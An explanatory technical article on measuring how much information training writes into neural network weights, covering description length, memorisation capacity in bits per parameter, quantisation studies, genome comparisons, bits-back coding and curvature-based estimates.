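# How many bits of information training writes into neural network weights

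## What a bit in a weight or a genome means

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Programmers usually start the weights at random values, and training then changes them by gradient descent. The computer runs a small batch of examples through the network and scores the output with a number called the loss (lower is better). It then works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves every weight a small step that way. After many such steps, the network keeps information from the training data only in its weights, so one way to judge how much it has learned is to ask how many bits of information they hold. Biologists ask much the same question about genomes, which natural selection adjusts to the environment as training adjusts weights to data.

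Estimates of the number of bits in similar networks can differ by a factor of thousands. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares several for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images with ten possible labels. The weights of one network with 92.9% accuracy on new images took more than 428 million bits at the usual 32 bits each. A method for compressing trained networks still left over 14 million. A code that sends the labels in blocks, retraining the network on each block before sending the next, needed 45,300 bits for the labels and the model together, at 93.3% accuracy. These figures come from different networks, so the ratio of nearly 10,000 is only rough. A single network with a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits. That is about 200 times the 166,000 bits (50,000 × log₂ 10) needed to write out every CIFAR-10 label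 without a network, so most of those bits cannot be about the labels.

### Codes, surprise and the loss

The entropy of a random source is the smallest average number of bits per outcome that a code can use to record it. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome and the sum is over all outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss.

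Most classifiers and language models train on a related quantity, the cross-entropy loss. For each example, the network assigns a probability to every possible label, and the loss is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the correct one. If a sender and a receiver both have the network and the inputs, the sender can transmit all the labels in as many bits as the total loss, plus at most one more for the whole sequence. A label that the network gave probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one it gave probability 1/2 takes 1 bit.

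Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q), is the average number of extra bits per outcome needed to record outcomes from a distribution P with a code designed for another distribution Q. Recording the biased coin with a code designed for a fair one takes 1 bit per toss when 0.47 would be enough, so the divergence is 0.53 bits. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one random quantity reveals about another. If someone watches a fair coin toss and reports the result correctly nine times in ten, the report carries 0.53 bits about the toss. If they guess without looking, it carries 0 bits.

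A prior is a probability distribution over weights that the analyst fixes before looking at the data. Any probability distribution defines a code in which an item with probability q gets a code word of −log₂ q bits (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*). A weight setting with one chance in 1,024 under the prior therefore takes 10 bits to write down. The description length of a model is the length of a code from which a receiver can rebuild the model exactly. The term also applies to data that the receiver rebuilds with a model's help.

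### Four counts for one network

Much of the spread in published totals comes from four different quantities that all go by the name of information.

Storage size is the number of parameters times the numerical precision. It is a fact about the file.

Stored information is the number of bits that the final weights carry about the training data. It is usually formalized as the mutual information between the data and the weights, taken over the many datasets that training might have used. Yang and colleagues use the fact that, for weights of finite precision, this mutual information is at most the entropy of the weights, which is at most their average description length. The raw weight file is one such description, so its size is an upper bound on stored information, and usually a very loose one.

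Selected information is how improbable the final state would be without the training signal. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (Bernstein and Yue, 2021) defines it as minus the logarithm of the share of the prior that fits the training data without error. Suppose a network has 1,024 equally likely settings and 32 of them fit. Naming one particular setting takes 10 bits, but a random setting has a 1 in 32 chance of fitting, so the selected information is 5 bits. Counting parameters overstates the total because it includes the bits needed to distinguish between equally good solutions. A sender can describe a fitting network concisely by drawing random networks from a shared random-number generator until one fits, then sending the generator's seed and the number of draws. With better than 99.9% probability, the number of draws takes at most 10 bits more than the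 selected information.

*Measuring Optimization Power*, an earlier essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, presents a similar idea, with "ranks at least as high in some order of preference" in place of "fits the data". *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example in which getting the second-best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good.

Transmitted information is whatever passes through the channel from data to learner, whether or not the learner keeps it.

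### A random file and a thousand labels

A randomly initialised network with a million weights takes up 16 million bits in a common 16-bit format, which has one sign bit, eight exponent bits for the scale and seven bits for the fraction. For weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LCT*, calculate an entropy of 10.46 bits per weight, because the exponent takes few distinct values and its eight bits carry only 2.55 bits of information. A lossless compressor can therefore cut the file by about a third, but no code can shrink it further on average. The remaining ten million or so bits all come from the random initialisation, since the network has not yet been trained on any data.

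Trained networks look almost the same to such a compressor. Zhu and colleagues found exponent entropies of 2.58 to 2.70 bits in the largest parameter groups of Nemotron-H-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. *ZipServ* (2026) reports 2.57 to 2.74 bits for models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, or about 10.6 bits per weight in total, and *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) finds that the entropy of the sign and fraction bits is close to their full width. These figures treat each weight separately and would miss patterns across many weights. Even so, they show that a file's compressed size has little to do with learning. The random file also has a far shorter description than its entropy suggests, since anyone with the same generator can rebuild it from a seed of perhaps 64 bits. Its stored information about any dataset is zero, and so is its selected information, because any other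 draw would have done as well.

Suppose someone labels 1,000 images yes or no by tossing a coin, then trains this network on them. Each label conveys one bit. The network stores none of these bits if it keeps predicting fifty-fifty, and all 1,000 if it memorises the labels, since anyone who has the images can then run it and read the labels back. Researchers use this method to measure a network's capacity.

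Every random draw of weights produces exactly one pattern of yes and no over the 1,000 images. The shares of the prior that produce each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns therefore add up to one, and the average share is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Fitting labels chosen by coin toss takes 1,000 bits of selected information on average, and more if the initialiser favours some patterns over others.

| State of the network | Storage size (bits) | Transmitted by the labels | Stored about the labels | Selected |
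|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random weights | 16,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shown 1,000 coin-toss labels, kept nothing | 16,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Shown the same labels, memorised them | 16,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 or more on average |

Labels that follow a rule can need much less selection. If one random initialisation in 2⁵⁰ obeys the rule on all 1,000 images, the selected information is 50 bits. Bernstein and Yue use this contrast to argue that a network that fits n binary labels with far fewer than n bits cannot have memorised them and should do well on new cases.

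Blier and Ollivier tried false labels on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Ordinary gradient descent could fit the false labels. When they instead trained the network to minimise the joint code length of weights and labels, it settled at uniform guessing with no information in its weights. They conclude that with fake labels "no information is present in the model parameters". That is true of the network trained to minimise code length, but the one that fitted the false labels must store them in its weights to reproduce them. The stored labels don't help it classify new digits. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a measure that counts only the useful information, and for random labels it is zero on average however long training lasts.

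The same work calls the limit of one bit per binary label a common confusion, but the limit does hold on average. The paper's counterexample is a learner that considers m possible rules equally likely and sees one example that only a single rule gets right, which removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty at once. This can happen, but only rarely. With 1,024 rules, of which just one predicts "yes" for a given input, a "yes" conveys 10 bits but occurs once in 1,024 times, while a "no" conveys about a thousandth of a bit. The average is 0.011 bits, which equals the entropy of that label. The paper's formal proposition does not break the limit either, because its two conditions hold together only when there are as many rules as labels.

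### The same counts for a genome

DNA has four letters, so each site in a genome takes 2 bits to store. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, put the most information it can hold at 6 billion bits, which is its storage size.

*Evolution of Biological Complexity* proposes measuring the information stored in a genome by how much it encodes about the environment in which it evolved. A convenient estimate counts the sites where selection removes changes and assigns 2 bits to each. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) applies this method to humans in order to reject it. At least 7% of the human genome is under this kind of selection, which gives 49 of its 700 megabytes, or nearly 400 million bits.

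Hledík and colleagues measure selected information as the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes under selection and the distribution under neutral evolution, meaning mutation and chance without selection. If selection determines the letter at n sites and leaves the rest to chance, the divergence is 2n bits, which matches the site count. The two measures differ when selection only slightly changes the odds at many sites, each of which then holds a small fraction of a bit.

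Information passes from the environment to the genome through differences in survival and reproduction. Hledík and colleagues express these differences as a cost of selection, the variation in relative fitness within a population in one generation, measured in bits. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, the cost is 1 bit. As with the labels, a population may keep none of the information it receives. Once it has adapted and reached a balance, selection still removes new harmful mutations every generation, so the cost continues while the information in the genome stays level.

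Peck and Waxman also describe a genome that resembles the random file. It comes from the NK model, a mathematical model of evolution, in the extreme version where every site affects how much every other site contributes to fitness. A population starts at a random sequence of 5 million sites and evolves until any single change would lower its fitness. This takes about 17 beneficial mutations on average, which alter about one site in 300,000. Because every site now matters to fitness, the site count gives 10 million bits, almost all of them for letters unchanged from the random starting sequence.

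In this version of the model, neighbouring sequences have unrelated fitness values and each sequence has 15 million neighbours one change away, so a random sequence has about one chance in 15 million of already being a peak. By that reckoning, selection accounts for roughly 24 bits. Hledík and colleagues suggest rerunning evolution under identical conditions to see what recurs, which would reveal the error. In the NK case, a second run from a new random sequence would match the first at only about one site in four, as any two random sequences would.

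### Why every count needs a reference and a tolerance

Weights are improbable only relative to some distribution, which the analyst has to choose. Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step regardless of the data. After long training, the weights may be so small that the initialiser would almost never have produced them. This shrinkage counts as a great deal of selected information when measured against the initialiser, but as none when measured against a run with the same decay and no data. The second reference is the counterpart of neutral evolution, in which selection is absent but the other evolutionary forces still act. Genomes also need an outside reference, and *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences* calls the information content of a genetic string, taken without an environment, "a meaningless concept".

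The number of bits needed to specify a weight depends on the prior and on how much rise in loss the analyst accepts. Suppose the prior is uniform between −1 and 1, and the loss stays acceptable anywhere inside a window 0.25 wide. The window is one eighth of the range, so specifying the weight takes 3 bits. If the analyst accepts only a much smaller rise in loss and the window narrows to a width of 1/512, the weight takes 10 bits. If the prior instead runs from −8 to 8 and the window is 0.25 wide, it takes 6 bits.

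The count means little if it allows no tolerance. Yang and colleagues note that mutual information between data and weights can be infinite when training is deterministic. Real numbers have infinitely many digits, and two slightly different datasets will generally lead to weights that differ in some distant digit. Those digits identify the dataset even if rounding them off would not change what the network does. Finite precision makes the total finite, but the count can still include digits that don't affect the network's behavior.

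Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) build the tolerance into the definition in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* They replace the fixed weights with a distribution Q over nearby settings, and choose Q to minimise its average loss plus β times D(Q‖P). P is a reference distribution fixed in advance, and β sets how much extra loss is acceptable to save one bit. The information in the weights is D(Q‖P) at that minimum. A larger β gives a wider Q and fewer bits. They regard the whole curve traced by varying β as the result, and think any single point on it has little meaning.

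The number of bits in a genome also depends on a tolerance, in this case the standard of fitness. Peck and Waxman's measure is within 4 bits of log₂(N/n), where N is the number of possible types of organism and n is the number at least as fit as the one observed. A lower standard increases n, so the measure falls.

Changing the prior can reverse which of two networks holds more information. Achille and colleagues compare the choice of code to the choice of a unit of measurement, but a change of unit multiplies every total by the same factor and so keeps the networks in the same order. For example, a company might slightly adjust a large language model for customer service and also train a small network from scratch. Under a prior centred on random initial weights, the language model holds far more information. Under a prior centred on the language model's weights before the adjustment, it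 may hold less than the small network does under a prior given by its own initialiser.

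## How much a parameter can hold, measured with random data

Most estimates of the number of bits in a network depend on the choice of prior. A capacity experiment, like the one with coin-toss labels, needs no prior because it measures how much random data a network can learn to reproduce. Capacity is the largest such amount across all datasets.

The data have to be random because a network can partly predict ordinary text it has never seen. Suppose a sentence takes 100 bits to encode without using the rules of English, 30 bits with a language model trained on other text, and 10 bits with a model whose training text included the sentence. General knowledge of English saves the first 70 bits, and memory of the sentence saves the other 20. Uniformly random strings have no rules to learn, so any bits a network saves on them come from memory.

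### How the experiment works

The experimenter first draws random strings of tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes), with every token equally likely. With 2,048 possible tokens, each token takes 11 bits to specify, so a string of 64 takes 704 bits. A newly initialised network then trains on the strings, usually seeing each one many times, and learns to predict every token from the ones before it.

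If the trained network gives a token probability p, encoding that token takes −log₂ p bits, which saves log₂ V + log₂ p bits compared with guessing uniformly among the V possible tokens. The number of bits stored is the sum of these savings over the whole dataset. A network that guesses uniformly saves nothing, while one that predicts every token with certainty saves all 704 bits of each string. Confident wrong predictions can make a string's saving negative, and some experimenters count such strings as zero.

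The experimenter repeats this with larger and larger datasets. An idealised network with a million parameters might hold 3.6 million bits. It can completely store 1,000 strings, which contain 704,000 bits, and it can also store 5,000. A dataset of 20,000 strings contains 14 million bits, but the network still stores only 3.6 million, or about 180 bits per string. Dividing the highest total stored by the number of parameters gives 3.6 bits per parameter.

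The total can also fall when the dataset is too large for the training budget. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applies the test to small sets of weights trained on top of a frozen model. It reports several totals of zero on its largest datasets, because 16,000 training steps did not bring any string below 704 bits. Measured capacity therefore depends on the training procedure, and a better procedure might store more.

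### Memorisation and generalisation

In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of transformer language models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. Using random strings, they estimated that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the estimate only from about 3.5 to about 3.8, so training used hardly any of the 16 extra bits to store data.

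They also divide the information a model contains about real text into two parts. Generalisation is information about the process that generates such text, and unintended memorisation is information about the particular dataset. In the example sentence above, generalisation is the 70 bits and unintended memorisation is the 20 bits.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on growing amounts of real text, the models memorised until their capacity was full. After that point, unintended memorisation fell and the models began to generalise. A likely reason is that a network with no room for more passages can lower its loss only by learning patterns that many passages share.

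### Two bits of fact per parameter

To measure a narrower kind of storage, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, giving each a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Specifying one of 200 birth cities takes 7.6 bits and one of 67,200 birth dates takes 16 bits. All six attributes together take 47.6 bits per person. With 10 million people and 160 million possible names, specifying which names exist takes about 4 more bits per person.

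The wording of a biography changed from one appearance to the next, so Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the loss on names and attribute values. After each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, models based on GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) stored about 2 bits per parameter across many sizes and shapes. After 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. The models could both recite the biographies and answer questions about the people.

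The estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits do not necessarily contradict each other. A network trained on the biographies must also learn sentence structure and recognise the same fact in many wordings, which probably takes up some of the weights without adding to the number of bits counted.

### Why one study found 0.8 bits

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the capacity of small transformers to see whether it explains when grokking happens. Grokking is when a network fits its training data long before it does well on new cases. Each example was a random string of four tokens with one of 115 labels chosen at random, worth 6.8 bits. They trained networks of six sizes on datasets of eight sizes, from 1,000 to 9,300 examples, and ran each combination twice. They then fitted a straight line to the most bits memorized at each network size, and its slope was 0.785 bits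 per parameter. A line forced through the origin has a slope of 0.83.

Several features of this setup could have lowered the figure. The networks trained with the same settings as in the grokking experiments, including strong weight decay of 0.1% per step and dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal signals during training. Both hinder the small, exact adjustments needed to memorise arbitrary labels. Training also stopped after 100 passes through the data without a clear improvement, or after 5,000 passes at most, and the measurement used only the final weights.

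The time limit may matter a good deal, because memorising slows sharply as a network fills. In a separate experiment, Song and Ye found that the number of passes through the data needed to learn random labels rises exponentially with the share of capacity the labels occupy. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes at a tenth of capacity and about 3,100 at half.

The networks were also tiny, with roughly 5,600 to 20,700 parameters. Between a quarter and two-fifths of the parameters were in tables that convert tokens into internal numbers and back, which may store random labels less efficiently than the rest. Each example asked for only one label, whereas a language model trained on random strings has to predict every token. Song and Ye did not vary these settings in the capacity experiment, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed. They describe their totals as values achieved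 and don't claim an upper bound.

### Does capacity grow in proportion to size?

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) summarizes recent work as finding that capacity grows linearly with the number of parameters, at a few bits per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* They attribute the earlier results to short training and too little tuning, and they allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact. Their facts were random triples of the form (Paris, capital of, France), and a network passed only if it got every one right.

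The experiments used single-layer transformers of varying width, which is the number of values that represent each token. Across eleven datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the width needed grew as the logarithm of the number of facts. The number of weights inside the layer therefore grew as the square of that logarithm, far more slowly than the number of facts.

This count leaves out the embedding table, which has one row for every entity and relation. In these experiments the number of entities and relations rises with the number of facts, N, so the table grows roughly as N log N. The information in the facts grows at the same rate, because picking one object out of n entities takes log₂ n bits. Once the table is included, the result is therefore consistent with the linear rule, in which each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. Basareh and colleagues are right, though, that short training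 makes capacity look smaller than it is, as the difference between 100 and 1,000 exposures in the biography experiments also shows.

Kajitsuka and Sato proved that roughly √N parameters are enough to memorise N facts. A million arbitrary yes-or-no answers contain a million bits, so a thousand parameters would each need a thousand bits of precision to hold them. Any claim about bits per parameter therefore depends on the precision of the parameters.

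### What rounding the weights reveals

Quantisation rounds weights to a coarser set of values. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, a 4-bit weight has 16 and a ternary weight has three. A rounded network cannot hold more bits than its file, so if a network still reproduces the same facts after rounding to 8 bits, those facts took up at most 8 bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding trained models to 8 bits per parameter did not reduce their capacity of 2 bits of fact per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, even though 4 bits is twice what the facts need. The loss probably occurred because rounding shifted weights that together encoded the facts.

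That explanation suggests networks should do better if trained at low precision from the start. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) tested this in *Linger and Lose*, using the same kind of biographies with 2.25 bits of fact per parameter, more than the models could store. The table shows each low-precision model's capacity as a share of a 16-bit model's.

| Precision during training | 2.5M parameters | 10M | 25M | 50M |
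|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 98% | 94% | 93% | 75% |
| 4-bit | 89% | 69% | 58% | 32% |
| 3-bit | 66% | 47% | 32% | 50% |
| Ternary | 36% | 24% | 9% | 6% |

At the smallest size, 4-bit training kept almost nine-tenths of the capacity, so most of the facts fit in 4 bits. The decline with size can't come from a lack of room, because the number of people grew along with the number of parameters. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced it to the larger ternary models losing, late in training, most of the facts they had stored. This happened when the step size stayed too long in a certain range. A different schedule of step sizes raised ternary capacity 2.7 times at 25 million parameters and 4.3 times at 50 million.

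Ordinary measures of quality largely failed to show the drop in capacity. At 25 million parameters, the ternary model held about an eleventh as many facts as the 16-bit model, but its perplexity, a standard error score computed from the loss, was only 1.6 times higher. With several other changes to the training recipe, capacity peaked at 0.35 to 0.40 bits per parameter, about a quarter of the log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits that a three-valued weight can hold. Rounding already trained models to fewer than 4 bits per weight left no measurable capacity with any of the methods tested.

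*Bit-wise Training of Neural Network Weights* (Ivan, 2022) looked for unused bits by training the individual bits of each weight. An image classifier with 32-bit weights reached normal accuracy on CIFAR-10 when only the sign and the next two bits could change and the other 29 stayed at random values. More than 90% of the file could therefore hold arbitrary data, including the weights of a different network. Data stored this way would be information in the file that training did not write.

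### A model with 70 billion parameters

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 1.12 trillion bits, or 140 gigabytes, at the common precision of 16 bits. The measured capacities give much smaller totals.

| Basis | Bits per parameter | Total (billion bits) | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage size at 16 bits | 16 | 1,120 | 140 |
| Storage size at 4 bits | 4 | 280 | 35 |
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 252 | 31.5 |
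| Facts, 1,000 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 140 | 17.5 |
| Facts, 100 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 70 | 8.8 |
| Random labels, small networks (Song and Ye) | 0.785 | 55 | 6.9 |

The capacity range is 55 to 252 billion bits, or 5% to 22.5% of the 16-bit file. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is well below even the low end. However, the range is extrapolated from much smaller models. The largest model in the 3.6-bit study was 47 times smaller than this one, and the largest in the 0.785-bit capacity experiment was more than three million times smaller.

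These totals are upper limits on what training wrote into the model, because a network that finds a pattern needs far fewer bits than one that memorises. One of Song and Ye's tasks was division modulo 113, which is arithmetic that uses only the numbers from 0 to 112. Listing the answers in the training set takes about 43,300 bits, so at 0.785 bits per parameter a network would need about 55,000 parameters to memorise them. Networks slightly smaller than that got nearly every answer right, including answers they had not trained on. Somewhat larger networks could have memorised the whole set, but they learned the rule, with no delay between fitting the training data and handling new cases.

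A network can also fill its capacity with useless data. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven tokens of junk text with every useful token, the models stored 20 times fewer useful facts than without the junk, even though each fact still appeared 100 times in training. Starting every useful passage with a special marker narrowed the gap to a factor of two. How many bits a large model absorbs in pretraining has to be measured separately.

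Better training might bring the measured capacity closer to the storage size, which is the only strict limit. Capacity also leaves out any trace of the data in digits of the weights that don't affect the output.

### Estimating the size of closed models

Companies that sell access to the largest language models usually keep their parameter counts secret. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, uses factual capacity to estimate them. A model can't work out from general principles what year a museum opened, so if it knows the year, it must have stored it. If a parameter holds at most 2 to 3.6 bits of fact, the number of facts a model knows sets a minimum for its parameter count.

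Li put together 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers, from well-known facts to the research topics of little-cited scientists. A model's score is the share it answers correctly. Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count (R² of 0.91). When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. For a closed model, the 90% prediction interval extends about a factor of three in either direction. The method underestimates the size of models that often refuse to answer.

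These estimates depend little on the capacity limit. Li puts a founding year at about 9 bits. If every question carried that much, all 1,400 answers would come to 12,600 bits, which 6,300 parameters could hold at 2 bits each. The questions are useful because they sample a much larger body of equally obscure facts, and the estimates use the fitted line instead of counting those facts. They therefore assume that closed models were trained in much the same way as the open ones. A company that showed its model rare facts ten times as often could make the model look larger, since extra exposures raise the bits stored per parameter.

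The probes do agree with the laboratory results on mixture-of-experts models, in which each input passes through only some of the weights. Li found that the total number of parameters predicts these models' scores better than the number used on each input (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). Allen-Zhu and Li had found that models with 32 experts used only 8.8% of their parameters on each input but lost just a factor of 1.3 in capacity. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of heavily quantised small models that can still write rare words but no longer define them, draws a similar inference from two such models.

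Across 100 open models with known release dates, Li found no significant improvement over time in factual scores at a given model size, although by one estimate the number of parameters needed for a given level of general capability halves about every three and a half months. A fixed ceiling on bits per parameter would keep factual scores flat, but the flat scores could equally mean that developers have not changed how often their models see rare facts.

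## Noise on the weights, Fisher information and the cost of precision

Capacity tests give an upper limit on what a network could have stored. An analyst can instead count the bits in a particular trained network by calculating how long a message must be to send the network to someone who does not have it.

The two-part code is the simplest message of this kind. A sender has the inputs and labels of a training set, and a receiver has only the inputs. They agree beforehand on the network's architecture and a code for its weights. The sender transmits the weights first and then the labels, encoded with the network's predictions, so the second part takes as many bits as the training loss. The sender chooses the weights that minimize the total length.

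The length of the first part depends on how many digits of each weight the sender writes out. Too few digits make the network predict badly, so the labels take more bits to encode, while too many lengthen the first part without improving the predictions. Yang and colleagues point out that any two-part code for a large network has to fix this precision, and that the choice changes how the total length is divided between the two parts.

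A very small network can be encoded explicitly in full. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, wrote each weight as a signed fraction, so 1/10 has a short code and 0.02234 (1117/50,000) has a long one, although it is smaller. One network that perfectly predicts strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's took 139 bits, including the list of its units and connections. A search that started from this network and minimised the total message length stayed at 139 bits. A search that penalised the squares of the weights ended at 600 bits, with a loss on test strings 11.4% above the best possible. Abudy and colleagues point out that a small weight can still contain a lot of information in its later digits. Their code length has no gradient, so they searched with a genetic algorithm, which mutates networks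 at random and keeps the better ones.

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) begins with a code whose length has a gradient. The code rounds every weight to the same fine grid and assumes that weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero. The number of bits needed to encode a weight is then a constant plus a multiple of its square, and the squared term is the ordinary weight decay penalty. Hinton and van Camp called the uniform grid a "terrible waste of bits", because a network may work perfectly well with some weights known only roughly.

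### Noisy weights and the bits-back argument

Their solution was to send noisy weights. The sender describes each weight by a distribution Q, for example a normal distribution with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.01, and the network has to work when its weights are drawn at random from Q. A wide distribution takes few bits to send, even though describing a distribution seems to require more information than describing a single number.

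Sender and receiver first agree on a prior P for the weight. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw an exact value w from Q, on a grid with a very fine spacing t, and transmits w in the code that P defines, which takes −log₂(t·P(w)) bits. The sender then transmits the labels, encoded with the network that uses the drawn values. The receiver now has the complete training set, so it can run the same learning algorithm, arrive at the same Q, and work out from Q and w which random bits the sender used. Those bits could have been any other message, so the receiver has gained −log₂(t·Q(w)) useful bits, which the sender can subtract from the length of the transmission.

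The spacing t appears in both amounts and cancels, leaving a net log₂(Q(w)/P(w)) bits. Averaged over draws from Q, this net number of bits is the KL divergence D(Q‖P). Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit the argument to Wallace in 1990, three years before Hinton and van Camp.

Suppose the prior has mean zero and standard deviation s, and Q has mean m and standard deviation σ. The divergence is then

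D(Q‖P) = ln(s/σ) + (σ² + m²)/(2s²) − ½

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits. With s = 0.1, σ = 0.01 and m = 0.05, the three terms are 2.303, 0.130 and −0.5. They add up to 1.93 nats, or about 2.8 bits.

Counting the bits sent and recovered gives the same answer. On a grid with spacing 0.0001, the sender uses 11.5 bits on average to transmit the drawn value and the receiver recovers 8.7 bits, a difference of 2.8 bits. A grid ten times finer would add 3.3 bits to both figures, so the difference would stay the same.

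Most of the total comes from the ratio of the prior's width to the noise's width. Doubling the noise to 0.02 cuts the total to 1.8 bits, and making the prior ten times wider raises it to 5.9. The mean adds only 0.18 bits, because 0.05 is a typical value under a prior of width 0.1. A weight whose Q is the same as the prior adds no bits, whatever value the file stores for it.

Hinton and van Camp tested the method on a network of 521 weights that predicted how effective a peptide molecule was from 128 numbers describing it. They trained the network on 105 molecules and measured its squared error on 420 others, as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average. Without noise or a penalty on the weights, the network scored 0.967, hardly better than guessing the average. With noise and the full penalty, the best of five runs scored 0.286, compared with 0.317 for carefully tuned weight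 decay.

The shortest message came from a different network, one that always guessed the average and whose weights were all equal apart from one output setting. Hinton and van Camp called this result "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their code. To avoid this solution, they started the penalty on the weights at a twentieth of full strength and raised it gradually. They had also allowed the data to shape the prior and had ignored the small number of bits needed to send that prior to the receiver.

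Their exact calculation worked only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* later presented a version that samples the noise and so works for most architectures.

### Flat minima

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) reached much the same count with a geometric argument in *Flat Minima*. The loss forms a landscape over all possible settings of the weights, and the trained network sits at the bottom of a valley. The flatter the valley, the further the weights can move before the outputs change noticeably, and the less precisely they need to be described.

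"Flat Minima" (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) defines a box around the trained weights inside which the network's outputs stay almost the same. The box extends a distance Δᵢ on either side of weight i, and describing the weights takes −Σ log₂ Δᵢ bits plus a constant. The code behind this formula halves an agreed range until the interval containing the weight fits inside the box, and it uses one bit to record each choice of half. For example, if a weight is 0.3 and can vary by 0.1, and the agreed range is −1 to 1, four halvings lead to the interval from 0.25 to 0.375, so the weight takes 4 bits.

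Many boxes satisfy the condition on the outputs. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber pick the one in which each weight's allowed movement changes the outputs by the same amount, so a weight to which the outputs are ten times as sensitive gets a side one tenth as long. The halving code needs an agreed starting range, which amounts to a uniform prior over weights, although they present their method as not requiring a choice of prior. Their formula can rank networks without a chosen range, but it needs one to give a total number of bits.

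The bit count for a box is also related to selected information, which is minus the logarithm of the share of the prior that fits the data. If Q is the prior restricted to all the settings that fit, D(Q‖P) equals the selected information. Any other Q made up only of fitting settings gives a larger D(Q‖P). A box around one solution therefore gives an upper estimate of the selected information, because it leaves out solutions elsewhere.

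In one experiment, networks learned to classify points by the sign of one coordinate from 200 noisy examples, 5% of them mislabelled on average. The lowest possible error rate on this task is 9.27%. Ten networks trained in the usual way ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, while ten trained from the same starting weights with a penalty on the flatness formula ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. The networks in the second group used a single hidden unit with an input weight of 30 or −30. Weight decay would heavily penalize a weight this large, but the weight has a short code because the unit acts almost as a switch, so an input weight of 29 would work nearly as well.

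### From curvature to bits

The box method assumes independent limits on each weight. A Gaussian version also handles combinations of weights, and it finds the best noise with a formula instead of a search. It uses Achille and colleagues' definition of information in the weights, in which Q minimises the average loss plus β times D(Q‖P).

The loss is approximately quadratic near a minimum, so a small displacement δ from the trained weights w* raises it by about ½δᵀHδ. Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, summed over the training set, which measures curvature. If the displacement is random, with mean zero and covariance Σ, the loss rises on average by about ½ tr(HΣ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

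Let the prior be normal with variance s² for every weight. The parts of D(Q‖P) that depend on Σ are ½ tr(Σ)/s² − ½ ln det Σ, where det is the determinant. The best noise minimises

½ tr(HΣ) + β[½ tr(Σ)/s² − ½ ln det Σ].

Setting the derivative with respect to Σ to zero gives

Σ⁻¹ = H/β + I/s²,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse of a variance is a precision, so the formula adds the precision that the data demand, H/β, to the precision that the prior already supplies.

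Putting this Σ back into the divergence gives a total of three terms for a network with k weights:

D(Q‖P) = ½ ln det(I + (s²/β)H) + ½[tr(Σ)/s² − k] + ‖w*‖²/(2s²).

The first term is the log-determinant, which usually dominates. The second corrects for the noise that remains in each direction, and the third penalizes the distance between the trained weights and the centre of the prior.

Achille and colleagues write the formula with β/2 in place of β because they omit the factor of one half from the quadratic rise in the loss. They also subtract k where the calculation gives k/2. Their version would give a perfectly flat direction a negative KL divergence, which is impossible.

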